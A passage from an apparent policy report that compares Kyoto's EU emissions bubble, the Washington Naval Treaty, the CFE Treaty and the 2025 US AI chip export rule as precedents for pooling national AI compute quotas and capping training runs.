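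In a compute bubble the arithmetic would be the same, but the allowances would probably move in the opposite direction. States with quotas too small to be useful would pass them to whichever member had the data centre. The Union's arrangement mostly moved tonnes from its largest emitter to countries that wanted to catch up, so it offers little evidence about a group that gathers its allowances in one place.

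### Which members needed credits

The fifteen members emitted 18,801 million tonnes from 2008 to 2012, 820 million less than their joint allowance. Their average annual emissions were 11.8 per cent below the base-year level, according to the European Environment Agency's *Progress towards 2008–2012 Kyoto targets in Europe* (2014). Austria, Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg and Spain emitted more than their shares, though.

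Governments in this position could buy unused allowances from other countries or credits, each for a tonne of emissions avoided by a project abroad. The Agency listed seven members that depended on such purchases: the five above, Belgium and the Netherlands. Ireland and Portugal had also planned to buy, but forest growth and other carbon sinks closed their gaps. Luxembourg, which had the deepest nominal target, planned to buy credits each year equal to 22 per cent of its base-year emissions.

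Belgium and the Netherlands needed credits even though their total emissions were below their targets. The reason was the Emissions Trading System, the Union-wide market in which power stations and large factories must hold an allowance for every tonne they emit. Each government had set aside part of its national amount for these firms and had to cover emissions from cars, homes and farms with the rest. Firms that emitted less than expected kept their spare allowances, so the government could not use them to make up a shortfall.

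As of 2014, Italy's emissions outside the trading system were 104 million tonnes above the permitted level for the five years. Carbon sinks would offset 75 million and the credits it had bought another 10 million, leaving it about 18 million short. The Agency warned that the group's formal compliance depended on Italy closing this gap, even though the group as a whole had hundreds of millions of tonnes to spare.

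Although Article 4 compares combined emissions with combined amounts, each member owned its surplus, so spare tonnes in one country helped another only if the first country made them available. The European Environment Agency's *Questions and answers on… key facts about Kyoto targets* points out that a member with spare allowances could sell them to a country outside the group, keep them for later or cancel them. Britain had already passed a law to cancel its own. Similarly, a member of a compute coalition could sell unused quota that its partners were counting on, unless their agreement ruled this out.

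Italy's government said in 2014 that it had approved the purchase of the missing units. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found from the final data that every party with a target complied once purchases were counted. Nine of the 36 countries that took part fully had emitted more than their commitment and needed to buy units.

The bubble never came under much strain. In 2001 Michaelowa and Betz expected the fifteen members to exceed their target by about 325 million tonnes a year without further policies. Emissions instead fell by 9.7 per cent between 2008 and 2012 alone, and the European Environment Agency attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the Union's reductions in those years to the recession. It is therefore unclear how the members would have behaved if the group had missed its total and each had tried to blame the others.

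Michaelowa and Betz had also suggested closing the expected gap with other countries' spare allowances. Several eastern European countries due to join the Union had a surplus because their emissions had collapsed along with their heavy industry. They could not add this surplus to the Union's total after joining, but they could have formed their own bubble and transferred the surplus to the Union, which would have halved the gap. They did not form one, although several sold large amounts of their allowances. A treaty that restricts who may join a compute bubble would also need to restrict transfers between bubbles.

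### The penalty for overshooting

The penalty for exceeding an allowance was a ban on selling allowances and a deduction of 1.3 times the excess from the country's next allowance. Before it applied, UN experts checked the emissions figures, and countries then had 100 days to buy whatever they lacked. Only after that could the Protocol's compliance committee find a breach. If Italy had bought nothing and the other members' spare tonnes had not been available, its shortfall of 18 million tonnes would have reduced its next allowance by 23.4 million tonnes, about 1 per cent of the 2,410 million it received for 2013 to 2020.

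The extra 30 per cent works like interest on the tonnes that an overshooting country borrows from its next period, at roughly 5.4 per cent a year over five years. This is a reasonable remedy for carbon dioxide, because emitting a tonne less in the next period offsets most of the harm from a tonne too many in this one.

Deducting any excess from the next year's quota would work badly for compute. A coalition that exceeded the limit on a training run would keep the trained model even if its quota shrank the following year. Deductions could at best discourage states from exceeding their total quotas, and a limit on each run would have to rely on inspectors who could stop the run before it finished.

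The deduction also needs a later period to subtract from. The Protocol has no third period, as the Commission's closing report, available from EU Monitor, notes in explaining why the Union would not carry allowances forward. A country that overshot in the second period would therefore have had no later allowance from which to deduct tonnes.

### A shared account and twenty-nine national ones

In Doha in December 2012, governments agreed on a second period from 2013 to 2020. The Union's members, 28 once Croatia joined, formed a new bubble with Iceland and took on a joint cut of 20 per cent. The European Union's *Annex to TUP report*, which sets out the final accounting, gives their joint assigned amount as 37,604,433,280 tonnes and divides it as follows.

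| Account | Emissions it covers | Assigned amount (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Power stations and factories in the trading system | 15,813,089,338 |
| 28 member states and Iceland, each with its own share | Everything else, such as transport, buildings, farming and waste | 21,791,343,942 |
| Joint total | | 37,604,433,280 |

Phylipsen and Blok say the two accounts were separated because wide differences between national ceilings had made it hard to run a single market in which firms competed on equal terms. The researchers had considered a similar arrangement in 1997, in case the members failed to agree on national shares. It would have given heavy industry its own target, as if it were an extra member state.

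For the remaining emissions, the Commission proposed a formula in 2008 based on national income per head. The richest countries would have to cut emissions by 20 per cent from their 2005 level by 2020, and a country with average income by 12 per cent, while Bulgaria, the poorest, could emit 20 per cent more. Targets for the others lay on straight lines between these points, so a country halfway between Bulgaria and the average could emit 4 per cent more. Ireland, which in 1998 had been allowed to increase its emissions by 13 per cent, was now among the richest and faced a 20 per cent cut. Although the two figures have different base years, they show how quickly a share based on relative wealth can go out of date.

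The Commission did not apply this redistribution to the trading system, because extra allowances for firms in poorer countries would have distorted competition. Instead, it proposed to distribute the right to auction allowances, 90 per cent of it in proportion to each member's emissions under the system in 2005. The members thus shared one emissions account with no national portions, and each government received income from the auctions.

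This split is the closest parallel in the climate regime to a shared computing centre. A compute treaty could record training at the centre against a joint account and each state's domestic training against its own account. States would have to agree on how to divide what the centre produces, such as computing time or access to the models. They would also need to deduct the joint account from the national quotas, or they would count the same FLOP twice. The Union prevents this overlap by defining its joint account as the total minus all national amounts.

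Iceland is not a member of the Union but already took part in its trading system. It joined the shared target through a separate agreement, signed in Brussels in April 2015. The agreement (European Union, 2015) gives Iceland 15.3 million tonnes for its emissions outside the trading system and binds it to the Union's rules on monitoring and reporting. A committee of all the parties may add to the list of binding rules by consensus. No party may leave before the accounts for the period are closed.

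If Iceland fails to apply the agreement, or expects to fail, it must tell the committee and justify the failure to the members' satisfaction within 30 days. Otherwise it is in breach. It then loses the benefit of the shared target and must account for all its emissions, including those in the trading system, against its own treaty target of 20 per cent below the base year. The same happens if it objects to an addition to the list of rules. Its partners do not have to take it to court first.

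According to the European Commission's closing report, the group needed 33.7 billion tonnes of allowances to cover its emissions, about 10 per cent less than its joint limit. Governments also limited how many unused allowances countries could carry over from the first period to the second. The Commission reports that the Union, its members and all the other potential buyers declared that they would not buy any of this surplus.

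The Paris Agreement of 2015 still lets countries act jointly, under Article 4(16) to (18). The rules on notification and responsibility are much like Kyoto's, except that countries notify their joint terms when they submit their pledges. But under Paris, countries set their own targets, so they have no treaty allowances to combine. The Agreement also makes no deduction from a country that misses its pledge.

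### The institutions behind the bubble

Most coalitions would find the Union's arrangement hard to copy, because its members already shared a legislature and a court. The 2002 decision made each national share an obligation under Community law as well as under the Protocol. If a government neglected that obligation, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice, which could impose fines. Common legislation governed the trading system, and a common registry eventually recorded who held each allowance, although governments also kept national accounts for the Protocol.

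The Union's Cohesion Fund also helped by paying for transport and environmental projects in countries whose income per head was below 90 per cent of the Union average. Governments that accepted tighter limits so that poorer partners could emit more were already paying to help those partners catch up. They also expected to bargain with one another over many other subjects for years to come, so breaking a promise on emissions would have hurt them in later negotiations.

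Phylipsen and Blok examined what happened when others used the triptych method without this setting. Policymakers in Canada and China considered such calculations when dividing national targets among provinces, but none of them adopted the resulting shares. Political power decided the distribution, even though the provinces in each country shared a national government. Phylipsen and Blok argue that the difference lay in whether negotiators were involved in the analysis and accepted that circumstances justify unequal targets. They also observed that most countries believe their own circumstances entitle them to a larger share, which leaves no one willing to accept a smaller one.

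Iceland's case shows that a state can join such a group from outside when the conditions are easy. Its national amount was 0.04 per cent of the joint total, and it accepted rules that the others had written. Middle-sized states pooling compute would probably have no dominant partner whose rules the rest could adopt. Before their first joint training run, they would have to create an inspectorate and a common record of compute use, and agree on who would settle disputes.

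## The Washington Naval Treaty: fleet totals and a limit on each ship

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both fleet totals and individual ships, whereas the Kyoto Protocol limited each country's total emissions but not the size of any single source. The naval treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) for each of the five largest naval powers, and it forbade any new capital ship of more than 35,000 tons. The limit on each ship corresponds to a run limit, and at least one draft AI treaty cites the Washington treaty as a precedent.

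The United States called the conference in November 1921, when the American, British and Japanese governments were paying for large navies as well as their debts from the First World War. The five governments signed on 6 February 1922, and the treaty took effect in August 1923.

### Two limits in the 1922 text

Article IV of the treaty sets the totals in the table, and Article V sets the limit on each ship (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, UK Treaty Series, 1924).

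| Power | Total allowed (tons) | Ships of 35,000 tons this allows | Tonnage kept in 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 580,450 |
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 500,650 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | about 217,700 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | about 179,900 |

The totals applied to replacement ships, so navies would come down to them gradually as new ships replaced old ones, finishing in 1942. France and Italy reserved the right to divide their tonnage as they liked within the per-ship limit, so either could have chosen seven ships of 25,000 tons instead of five of 35,000.

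Navies had measured their ships in different ways, so the treaty set both limits in a common unit, standard displacement. This was the weight of a ship fully manned, armed and supplied for war but without fuel or spare water for its boilers. Ships already in service kept their old tonnage figures.

Article V covered any capital ship "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party. Two parties could not get round this by sharing the cost of an oversized ship, since both would be acquiring it, or by having one build the ship and the other own it. Article XV applied the same limit to ships that a party's yards built for countries outside the treaty. A limit on individual training runs would need similar wording to cover whoever pays for a run, carries it out, hosts it or receives the model.

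If France and Italy had merged their allowances, they would have had 350,000 tons, enough for ten ships of 35,000 tons. Their joint fleet would have been twice as large as either country's own, but the treaty would still have limited each ship to 35,000 tons.

Pooling has a slightly different effect when a member's total is smaller than the limit on one ship. Three countries with 20,000 tons each could each build one 20,000-ton ship. Together they could build one ship of 35,000 tons and one of 25,000, both larger than any of them could have built alone but within the treaty's limit on each ship. Pooling compute quotas smaller than the run limit would have the same effect.

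The negotiations over aircraft carriers show how a small total can limit a state. No carrier could exceed 27,000 tons, apart from an exception described below. Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum*, a press report from January 1922, says the Italian delegate objected that the tonnage proposed for Italy would allow only one carrier. Italy needed two so that one could always be in service, and he asked for double the allowance. Italy and France each received 60,000 tons. If Italy had failed, it could have shared carriers with a partner and taken turns using them, had the treaty allowed that. This is the strongest case for pooling small quotas, because the members gain continuous use of something that none of them could keep running alone.

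The comparison with AI has an important weakness. Governments chose the 35,000-ton limit to stop an expensive competition in which each bigger ship made the existing ones obsolete, not because a larger ship would have been uniquely dangerous. A navy's strength still depended largely on how many ships it had. For AI, the limit on each item is probably more important than the limit on the total. The treaty is good evidence that governments can combine the two kinds of limit, but it doesn't show where to set either one for compute.

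### One quota for the British Empire

Article IV sets a single tonnage total for the British Empire, which then included the self-governing Dominions of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. None of the Dominions had a separate total.

Sir John Salmond, a judge and New Zealand's delegate, described how this worked in his report to his prime minister, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922). The United States had invited the government of Great Britain, which chose to include delegates from the Dominions and India. These delegates spoke in the debates, and the whole British delegation held 25 separate meetings to agree on policy. When the conference voted, however, the British statesman Arthur Balfour answered yes or no for the Empire. Salmond wrote that if a Dominion had refused to sign, the treaty would still have bound the Empire, and the dispute would have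 been internal.

Salmond thought the Dominions had gained a voice in the Empire's foreign policy but no separate standing. Three days after the date of his report, however, the senator who moved the treaties in the Australian Senate called the vote a sign of Australia's "enhanced status" within the Empire, according to Hansard (1922). On tonnage, at least, the treaty's text supports Salmond.

This arrangement was much tighter than the European Union's bubble, because the Dominions brought no allowance of their own into the group. The Empire had the same total as the United States, so any capital ship in a Dominion's navy used up tonnage that the Royal Navy could have had. The treaty also needed no rule on fallback liability, since only the Empire answered to the other powers.

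One small member, Australia, lost the only capital ship its navy ever had as a result. The treaty names the British ships to be scrapped, and the twenty completed ships on the list include the battlecruisers *Australia* and *New Zealand*. New Zealand had paid for its namesake as a gift to the Royal Navy. HMAS *Australia* was the Australian navy's flagship, and in 1914 its presence had deterred a German squadron from attacking merchant shipping near Australia, according to Sea Power Centre - Australia's *A Loss More Symbolic Than Material?* (2004). The navy sank it off Sydney on 12 April 1924, and the rest of the fleet and hundreds of people in private boats followed it out, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia's *On This Day*. Australia's defence at sea then depended on four light cruisers of a 1906 design.

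The Sea Power Centre, a research body within the Australian defence department, argues that the government could have kept the ship. Australia had paid for the ship and controlled it, so Britain needed Australian consent to count it towards the Empire's cuts. The government could also have argued that a ship with 12-inch guns was no longer fit to fight modern battleships and should count as an old cruiser, a type whose total the treaty did not limit. If these arguments failed, Parliament could have declined to put the treaty into Australian law.

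This account is partly persuasive about what Australia could have demanded before the signing, but less convincing about what would have happened afterwards. The treaty names the ship, so the Empire could not have kept it and scrapped another of equal weight without asking the other four powers. If Salmond was right about the law, a refusal by the Australian Parliament would have left the Empire in breach without changing the treaty.

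In any case, the government did not want to fight for the ship. Its war loans came to 68 per cent of national income, it faced an election and demands for social spending, and the ship took the largest part of the navy's budget. It had put *Australia* in reserve before the conference. Prime Minister Billy Hughes told the House of Representatives that the treaty secured the balance in the Pacific for ten years, and the House agreed without a counted vote, according to the Star (Christchurch)'s *Washington Peace Treaty* (1922). By July 1924 the government was planning two new cruisers, according to Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1924). The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no total for cruisers, so Australia did not need a share of the Empire's allowance to build them.

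Australia was therefore not simply a victim of its larger partner, but if it had wanted to keep the ship, it would have had no written share to rely on. A small state that joins a compute coalition with a single quota would be in the same position unless the coalition's burden-sharing agreement, which divides the total among its members, guaranteed it a minimum.

### Why navies could not pool by handing over ships

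Under Article XVIII, each power agreed not to dispose of a warship "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer" if the ship might then join a foreign navy. Without this rule, a power with too many ships could have given some to a friendly country outside the treaty, whose fleet had no limit, and relied on that country's help in a war. Allies inside the treaty could also have gathered their best ships in one navy, as long as that navy stayed within its total.

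The treaty also had no procedure for transferring the allowance itself. France could not lend Italy 35,000 tons that it did not plan to use, whereas Kyoto let countries form a bubble or sell each other spare emission allowances. Pooling was possible only within the British Empire. The Dominions were not foreign powers, so the ban on transferring warships to foreign powers did not stop Britain from passing a ship to Australia or taking one back.

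Nothing in the treaty prevented two allied navies from fighting side by side. The drafters could allow this because allies could not combine two 35,000-ton ships into one 70,000-ton ship. Two states can, however, take turns training the same AI model, so a ban on moving chips between them would not be enough to stop them from pooling their allowances.

The United States read the ban literally. In the early 1930s Brazil asked to buy two American warships of 8,400 tons. Its ambassador believed the ban covered only ships above 10,000 tons, but Francis White, an assistant secretary of state, replied that the article covered "any vessel" (White, in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State*). The naval treaty signed in London in 1936 repeated the ban almost word for word (text held by the National Library of New Zealand).

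Brazil then asked to lease six old destroyers until its own were ready, and the U.S. State Department and President Franklin Roosevelt supported the idea. The United States would still have owned the ships, so it was doubtful whether the ban applied. Nobody settled the point, because Washington postponed the lease indefinitely in August 1937 after an informal protest from Argentina (Grey River Argus' *Lease of Destroyers* (1937)). The question would matter far more for compute, because AI developers routinely rent time on chips that belong to someone else. A treaty that banned only sales and gifts of chips would not cover this, one of the most common ways of sharing them. It would have to count the compute against the allowance of the state that uses it or ban renting as well.

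### Exceptions for named ships

The limit on each ship had exceptions from the start. Britain kept the battlecruiser *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was 6,200 over the limit. The treaty also let existing ships add up to 3,000 tons of protection against torpedoes and aircraft, so *Hood* could legally have reached 44,200 tons.

Other exceptions came from bargaining over the Japanese ship *Mutsu*, which Japan refused to scrap as the American plan proposed. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, the compromise let Japan keep it, the United States finish two battleships that were over 90 per cent complete, and Britain build two new ones within the 35,000-ton limit. Even after the two new British ships replaced four older ones, the British fleet would have been 558,950 tons, about 34,000 above the Empire's nominal total.

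Each power could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons instead of 27,000, and could build them from hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. These ships still counted toward its total carrier tonnage, so France and Italy, with 60,000 tons each, could not have built two full-size ships, which would have totalled 66,000 tons.

All these exceptions covered either listed ships or a fixed number of ships, and no power obtained one by sharing a total. They did little damage because everyone knew their extent in advance. A compute treaty would probably need similar exceptions for models that developers had trained above the run limit before it took effect. An exception for any group that can show a special need would be much harder to contain.

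### Understated tonnage

Each power had to tell the others when it began a new capital ship or carrier, and give its tonnage, length, width and depth in the water. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Other governments could count battleships in a harbour, but they had to accept the declared weight or estimate it from the dimensions.

Italy took advantage of this. Its *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth. In 1934 it began two battleships that it declared at 35,000 tons, but both displaced over 40,000. The fleet total depended on the same declarations, so a navy that understated each ship also understated its fleet.

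The three largest navies had a better record on capital ships, but the treaty required less of them than it appears to. They scrapped most of the ships on the lists, and the Americans gave up fifteen unfinished ships on which they had spent $332 million, by Salmond's account. Between the signing and the end of 1936, however, the three navies started only the two new British battleships. The London treaty of 1930 had extended the pause in building to 1936 (the article is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Fourteen years of compliance are therefore weak evidence that these navies would have respected the 35,000-ton limit while building at full speed.

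The size of an AI run would be harder to judge from outside than the size of a battleship. Satellites can show that a data centre is working, but they can't easily distinguish a run of 10^27 FLOP from one of 1.2 × 10^27. Without access to the operator's records, a limit on each run would encourage states to understate their runs, as Italy did with its ships.

### Japan's withdrawal

Japan objected to the totals. In December 1934 its ambassador, Hirosi Saito, told the American government that Japan wanted to end the "ratio system", under which it had three-fifths of the British or American tonnage. Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the treaty, but none had agreed, so it was acting alone (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). France had also criticised the ratios when it ratified the treaty in 1923, declaring that they did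 not reflect the powers' real maritime interests and could not extend to other types of ship.

Under Article XXIII, if one power gave notice, the treaty ended for all five, two years later at the earliest. Japan gave notice because it objected to its share of the totals, so the limit on each ship also ended at the end of 1936. In the new talks in London, Japan demanded a common upper limit for all navies and left when the others refused. Britain, the United States and France then agreed on a treaty that kept limits on the size of ships and dropped the totals. They had also found ship limits easier to accept in 1922, when they limited the size of cruisers but could not agree on how many each navy might have.

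For compute, this is a reason to put the run limit in a separate agreement from the quotas, or at least to keep it in force when a state leaves over its share. Even that would not have restrained Japan, which did not sign the new treaty. In November 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and took four years to complete. By contrast, a coalition that had already built a shared centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents for permitted runs could finish a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the limit, within eight months of leaving.

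## The CFE Treaty: ceilings for two groups of states and for any one member

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) set its main ceilings for groups of states. Of the 22 governments that signed it in Paris in November 1990, sixteen belonged to NATO and six to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each group had to divide its total among its members, as the European Union later did with its emissions target. The treaty also capped what any one state could hold, even if its allies were willing to give it more. The Kyoto negotiators never adopted a concentration limit of this kind.

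### Two levels of ceiling

The ceilings covered five kinds of weapon useful in a surprise attack, within an area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. Governments had 40 months after the treaty took effect to reduce their weapons to these levels. The ceilings in the table come from the treaty text, and the shares come from *Article VI*, an official American commentary on the treaty. Both are available from the Federation of American Scientists.

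| Weapon | Ceiling for each group | Ceiling for any one state | Soviet share, 1990 | Largest Western share, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 13,150 | 4,166 (Germany) |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,372 (United States) |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,175 | 3,523 (Turkey) |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,150 | 900 (Germany and Britain, each) |
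| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 518 (United States) |

Article VI, the sufficiency rule, sets the ceiling for any one state. Its stated aim was that no state should possess more than about a third of the weapons in the whole area. The tank ceiling is 13,300, a third of the 40,000 allowed across both groups. But that is two-thirds of one group's total, and for aircraft and helicopters the ceiling is about three-quarters of the group's total, so one state could hold most of its group's weapons and still comply.

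Only the Soviet Union came near the limit for a single member. It took the maximum in three of the five categories. Its tank allowance was slightly below the maximum and left 6,850 tanks for its five allies. Germany had the largest tank allowance in the West, at less than a third of the limit. The limit still mattered because a group could not waive it. If Poland and Hungary had offered the Soviet Union their entire tank allowances, it could have accepted only 150 more tanks.

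The treaty also limited where a group could put its weapons. In a central zone made up of Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Low Countries, each group could have at most 7,500 tanks in active units. On the northern and southern edges of Europe, known as the flanks, the limit was 4,700. A group with the full 20,000 tanks had to keep at least 3,500 of them in declared storage sites, each behind a fence with no more than three gates. A party had to give every other party 42 days' notice before removing tanks from storage, except for maintenance. The drafters evidently thought a tank in storage, or far from the front, was less of a threat than one in an active unit on the German border.

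### Shares, matched transfers and inspections

Under Article VII, the members of each group agreed on their shares, and each state notified all the others of its share when it signed. A state could lower its share without asking anyone. To raise it, the state had to give 90 days' notice, and if the increase would take the group over a ceiling, one or more other members of the group had to lower their shares by the same amount first or at the same time. A reduction by a member of the other group did not count.

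A member could not automatically use a partner's unused share. In the American commentary's example, the United States may hold 1,000 tanks but has only 500, and Germany cannot add the other 500 to its own forces. If the group has already allocated its whole total, Germany has to persuade one or more partners to formally give up 500. The Eastern group was in that position from the start, because its members' shares added up to the full 20,000 tanks. The Western group had left 858 unassigned, so its members could make some increases without matching cuts.

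Each state was solely responsible for staying within its own share, even if its group met the group total, so this was not joint fulfilment in the Kyoto sense. In November 1995 the Western group had 14,156 tanks, nearly 6,000 below its ceiling, according to figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, but a member with ten tanks more than its share would still have been in breach.

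The commentary gives a legal reason for this strictness. Only the member states were parties to the treaty, not the groups. Without fixed shares, all sixteen Western states might have been liable for one member's excess, and nobody could have determined whose tanks were surplus.

States exchanged information about their holdings every year, and each had to accept a set number of inspections in a given period. Allies could have used up a state's inspections by visiting one another, so Article XIV forbade states to inspect members of their own group as a way of evading verification. Enforcement was weaker than verification. Disputes went to a Joint Consultative Group of all the parties, which decided by consensus, so a state could block a finding against itself. The treaty also had no penalty comparable to Kyoto's deduction from the next allowance.

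The reductions were nevertheless large. RFE/RL puts the equipment destroyed by 1995 at 50,000 pieces. It is unclear how much of this the treaty caused, because the Warsaw Pact was collapsing during the negotiations. According to the encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty*, the new balance of forces would probably have come about anyway, though without binding commitments.

### When the Soviet share had eight heirs

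The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the treaty had come into force. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the new states had not agreed on who owned the equipment or who would destroy the excess, and NATO governments could not ratify until those states accepted their obligations. The *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (Federation of American Scientists, 1992) records the settlement that eight of them reached in Tashkent in May 1992.

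| State | Battle tanks | Combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 | 3,450 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 1,090 |
| Belarus | 1,800 | 260 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia (each) | 220 | 100 |
| Moldova | 210 | 50 |
| Kazakhstan (its European part only) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13,150 | 5,150 |

The totals match the Soviet share exactly, as they do for the other three categories. The eight also tightened the transfer rule among themselves, so that a state could raise its share only with a matching cut and the agreement of all the interested parties.

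The settlement worked because the successor states had a fixed total to divide and the other parties had a reason to wait for them. Implementation was less successful. The Federation of American Scientists describes successor states in the Caucasus that had trouble accounting for abandoned equipment during civil wars. If a state with a compute quota broke up, its chips might also all be in one data centre, which would leave one successor with the hardware and the others with quotas they could not use.

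The regional limits did not survive the Soviet break-up as well as the totals did. Negotiators had drawn the flank zones for a single Soviet Union. Russia inherited part of the Soviet flank allowance, at most 1,300 tanks with 600 of them in storage, and the northern Caucasus was now its southern border. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded a revision of the flank limits in June 1993. In November 1995 Moscow announced that it could not meet them and blamed the war in Chechnya. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* describes the compromise of the following year. Russia had 1,897 tanks in the zones and would have to come down only to 1,800 by May 1999, so the other parties had accepted most of the breach.

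### When members joined the other side

By 2004 all five of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies were in NATO. Czechoslovakia had split into two countries by then, and both had joined. The treaty listed the members of each group by name, so legally these countries still belonged to the Eastern group.

On the 1990 figures, those five allies had a combined share of 6,850 tanks and the original Western group had 19,142. NATO's members could therefore hold 25,992 tanks under a treaty meant to limit each side to 20,000. Most of the excess went unused, because Western armies held far fewer tanks than they were allowed. Even with the five allies at their full shares, the total using Western holdings of November 1995 would have been about 21,000. NATO still had far more tanks than Russia, whose share was 6,400.

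Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had no limits under the treaty. In 1990 their territory was a Soviet military district inside the treaty area, but they were not among the Soviet successor states that signed at Tashkent. They joined NATO in 2004 without becoming parties to the treaty, and the 1990 text had no procedure for new states to accede.

Russia's foreign ministry later said that NATO's expansion had led its members to "openly circumvent" the group limits, according to TRT World's *Russia officially withdraws from European armed forces treaty* (2023). The treaty's wording counts against this claim, because it limited named states rather than NATO, and its preamble recalls every party's right to belong to an alliance or not. But the preamble also lists eliminating military disparities in Europe as a purpose, and a treaty that still counted Poland on Russia's side no longer served it.

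The drafters foresaw that a state might change sides. Under Article XXI, any party could call an extraordinary conference if another announced that it was leaving its group or joining the other. The conference had to open within 15 days and would normally last no more than three weeks. But the treaty did not settle what would happen to the state's share, and any amendment needed every party's approval.

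Kyoto's similar freeze on existing commitments did the climate no extra harm. But the CFE ceilings were meant to balance two camps, and freezing the lists of members kept the ceilings formally equal while the actual membership of the camps changed.

### A repair that never took effect

In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul. It deleted the definition of the two groups (text published by the OSCE) and replaced the group ceilings with national and territorial ones. Its new preamble opened the treaty to other European states (Dutch government, 2001). Under national ceilings, a country could change alliance without changing any quota, and the Baltic states could have accepted limits of their own.

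All 30 parties had to ratify the new version. NATO's members refused while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, saying the troops' presence broke promises Russia had made in Istanbul. Russia called the link between the troops and the treaty illegitimate. Only Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan ratified the new version, so the 1990 version stayed in force.

Russia stopped applying the treaty in December 2007, although the text provides only for withdrawal. Several NATO members responded in 2011 by ending data exchanges with Russia and refusing its inspectors, according to Antena 3's *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it. The alliance called it "unsustainable"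 to observe limits that Russia did not (TRT World's *NATO formally suspends Cold War-era security treaty after Russia pullout*). In November 2026 European diplomats said they were ready to discuss reviving conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia, including limits on missile deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026).

### Which rules would work for compute

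A compute treaty could copy the sufficiency rule by capping any one member's share of a coalition's total compute. This would stop a large state from collecting its partners' quotas, but it would not prevent a large joint training run. A tank belongs to one army, but several states can own a data centre together and each count only part of its compute. The limits on massing tanks in central Europe are closer to a limit on the size of training runs, because they applied to the group's forces together, whichever member owned them.

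Matched transfers would also carry over, except that a state should be able to transfer only the quota it has not yet used. A tank ceiling limits a stock that inspectors can count at any time, while a compute quota is used up over the year. Suppose two states have quotas of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each. If the first could use 3 × 10^26 and then transfer its whole quota, the second could use 8 × 10^26. Together they would have used 1.1 × 10^27, although their quotas add up to 8 × 10^26.

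The 90 days' notice would matter more for compute than it did for tanks. A receiving state that already has a data centre could start a larger run without any shipment of hardware, so the notice may be the only signal. A centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so unless the notice period ends before the extra training starts, inspectors could learn of a transfer when much of the run is over. The ban on allies using up inspections on one another would need no change, and a coalition running a shared centre would be especially tempted to let its own members do the inspecting.

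A compute treaty should avoid tying quotas to blocs. Suppose a treaty gave an American-led group and a Chinese-led group 10^28 FLOP a year each, and a member with a quota of 10^27 changed sides. If it kept its quota, its new partners would have access to 1.1 × 10^28 and its old ones to 9 × 10^27. If the group totals stayed fixed instead, the groups would remain balanced and the old partners could divide the departing state's quota, but the new partners would have to give up some of their own quotas to make room, as they would for every new ally.

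Bloc totals can still be defended. In 1990 equal ceilings were easy to justify, and each alliance could settle its internal shares in private. Some of the CFE Treaty's problems also had little to do with its groups, mainly Russia's troops in Georgia and Moldova and its invasion of Ukraine. Rival powers might refuse a compute treaty that did not promise them parity. If they insist on bloc totals, the treaty should state from the start what happens to the quota of a member that changes sides. Once a particular state is about to switch, the bloc that stands to lose can veto any new rule, and either side can withhold ratification over an unrelated dispute.

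## The 2025 American rule that capped AI chips by country

The United States, acting alone, made the only attempt so far to cap AI chips country by country. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, it issued an export rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before exporters had to comply. The rule is therefore evidence of how officials thought a limit on national chip stocks could work, but not of how countries would have behaved under one.

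### Three classes of country

The rule's full text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It already required licences to sell advanced chips to China and some other countries, and the new rule extended that requirement to the whole world. The rule also applied to chips that factories abroad made with American technology. The Bureau sorted destinations into three classes.

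| Class | Destinations | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | No cap, and no licence for buyers that certified how they would use the chips |
| Middle class | All others, including seventeen EU members | Licences normally granted up to a national cap, then refused |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Licences normally refused |

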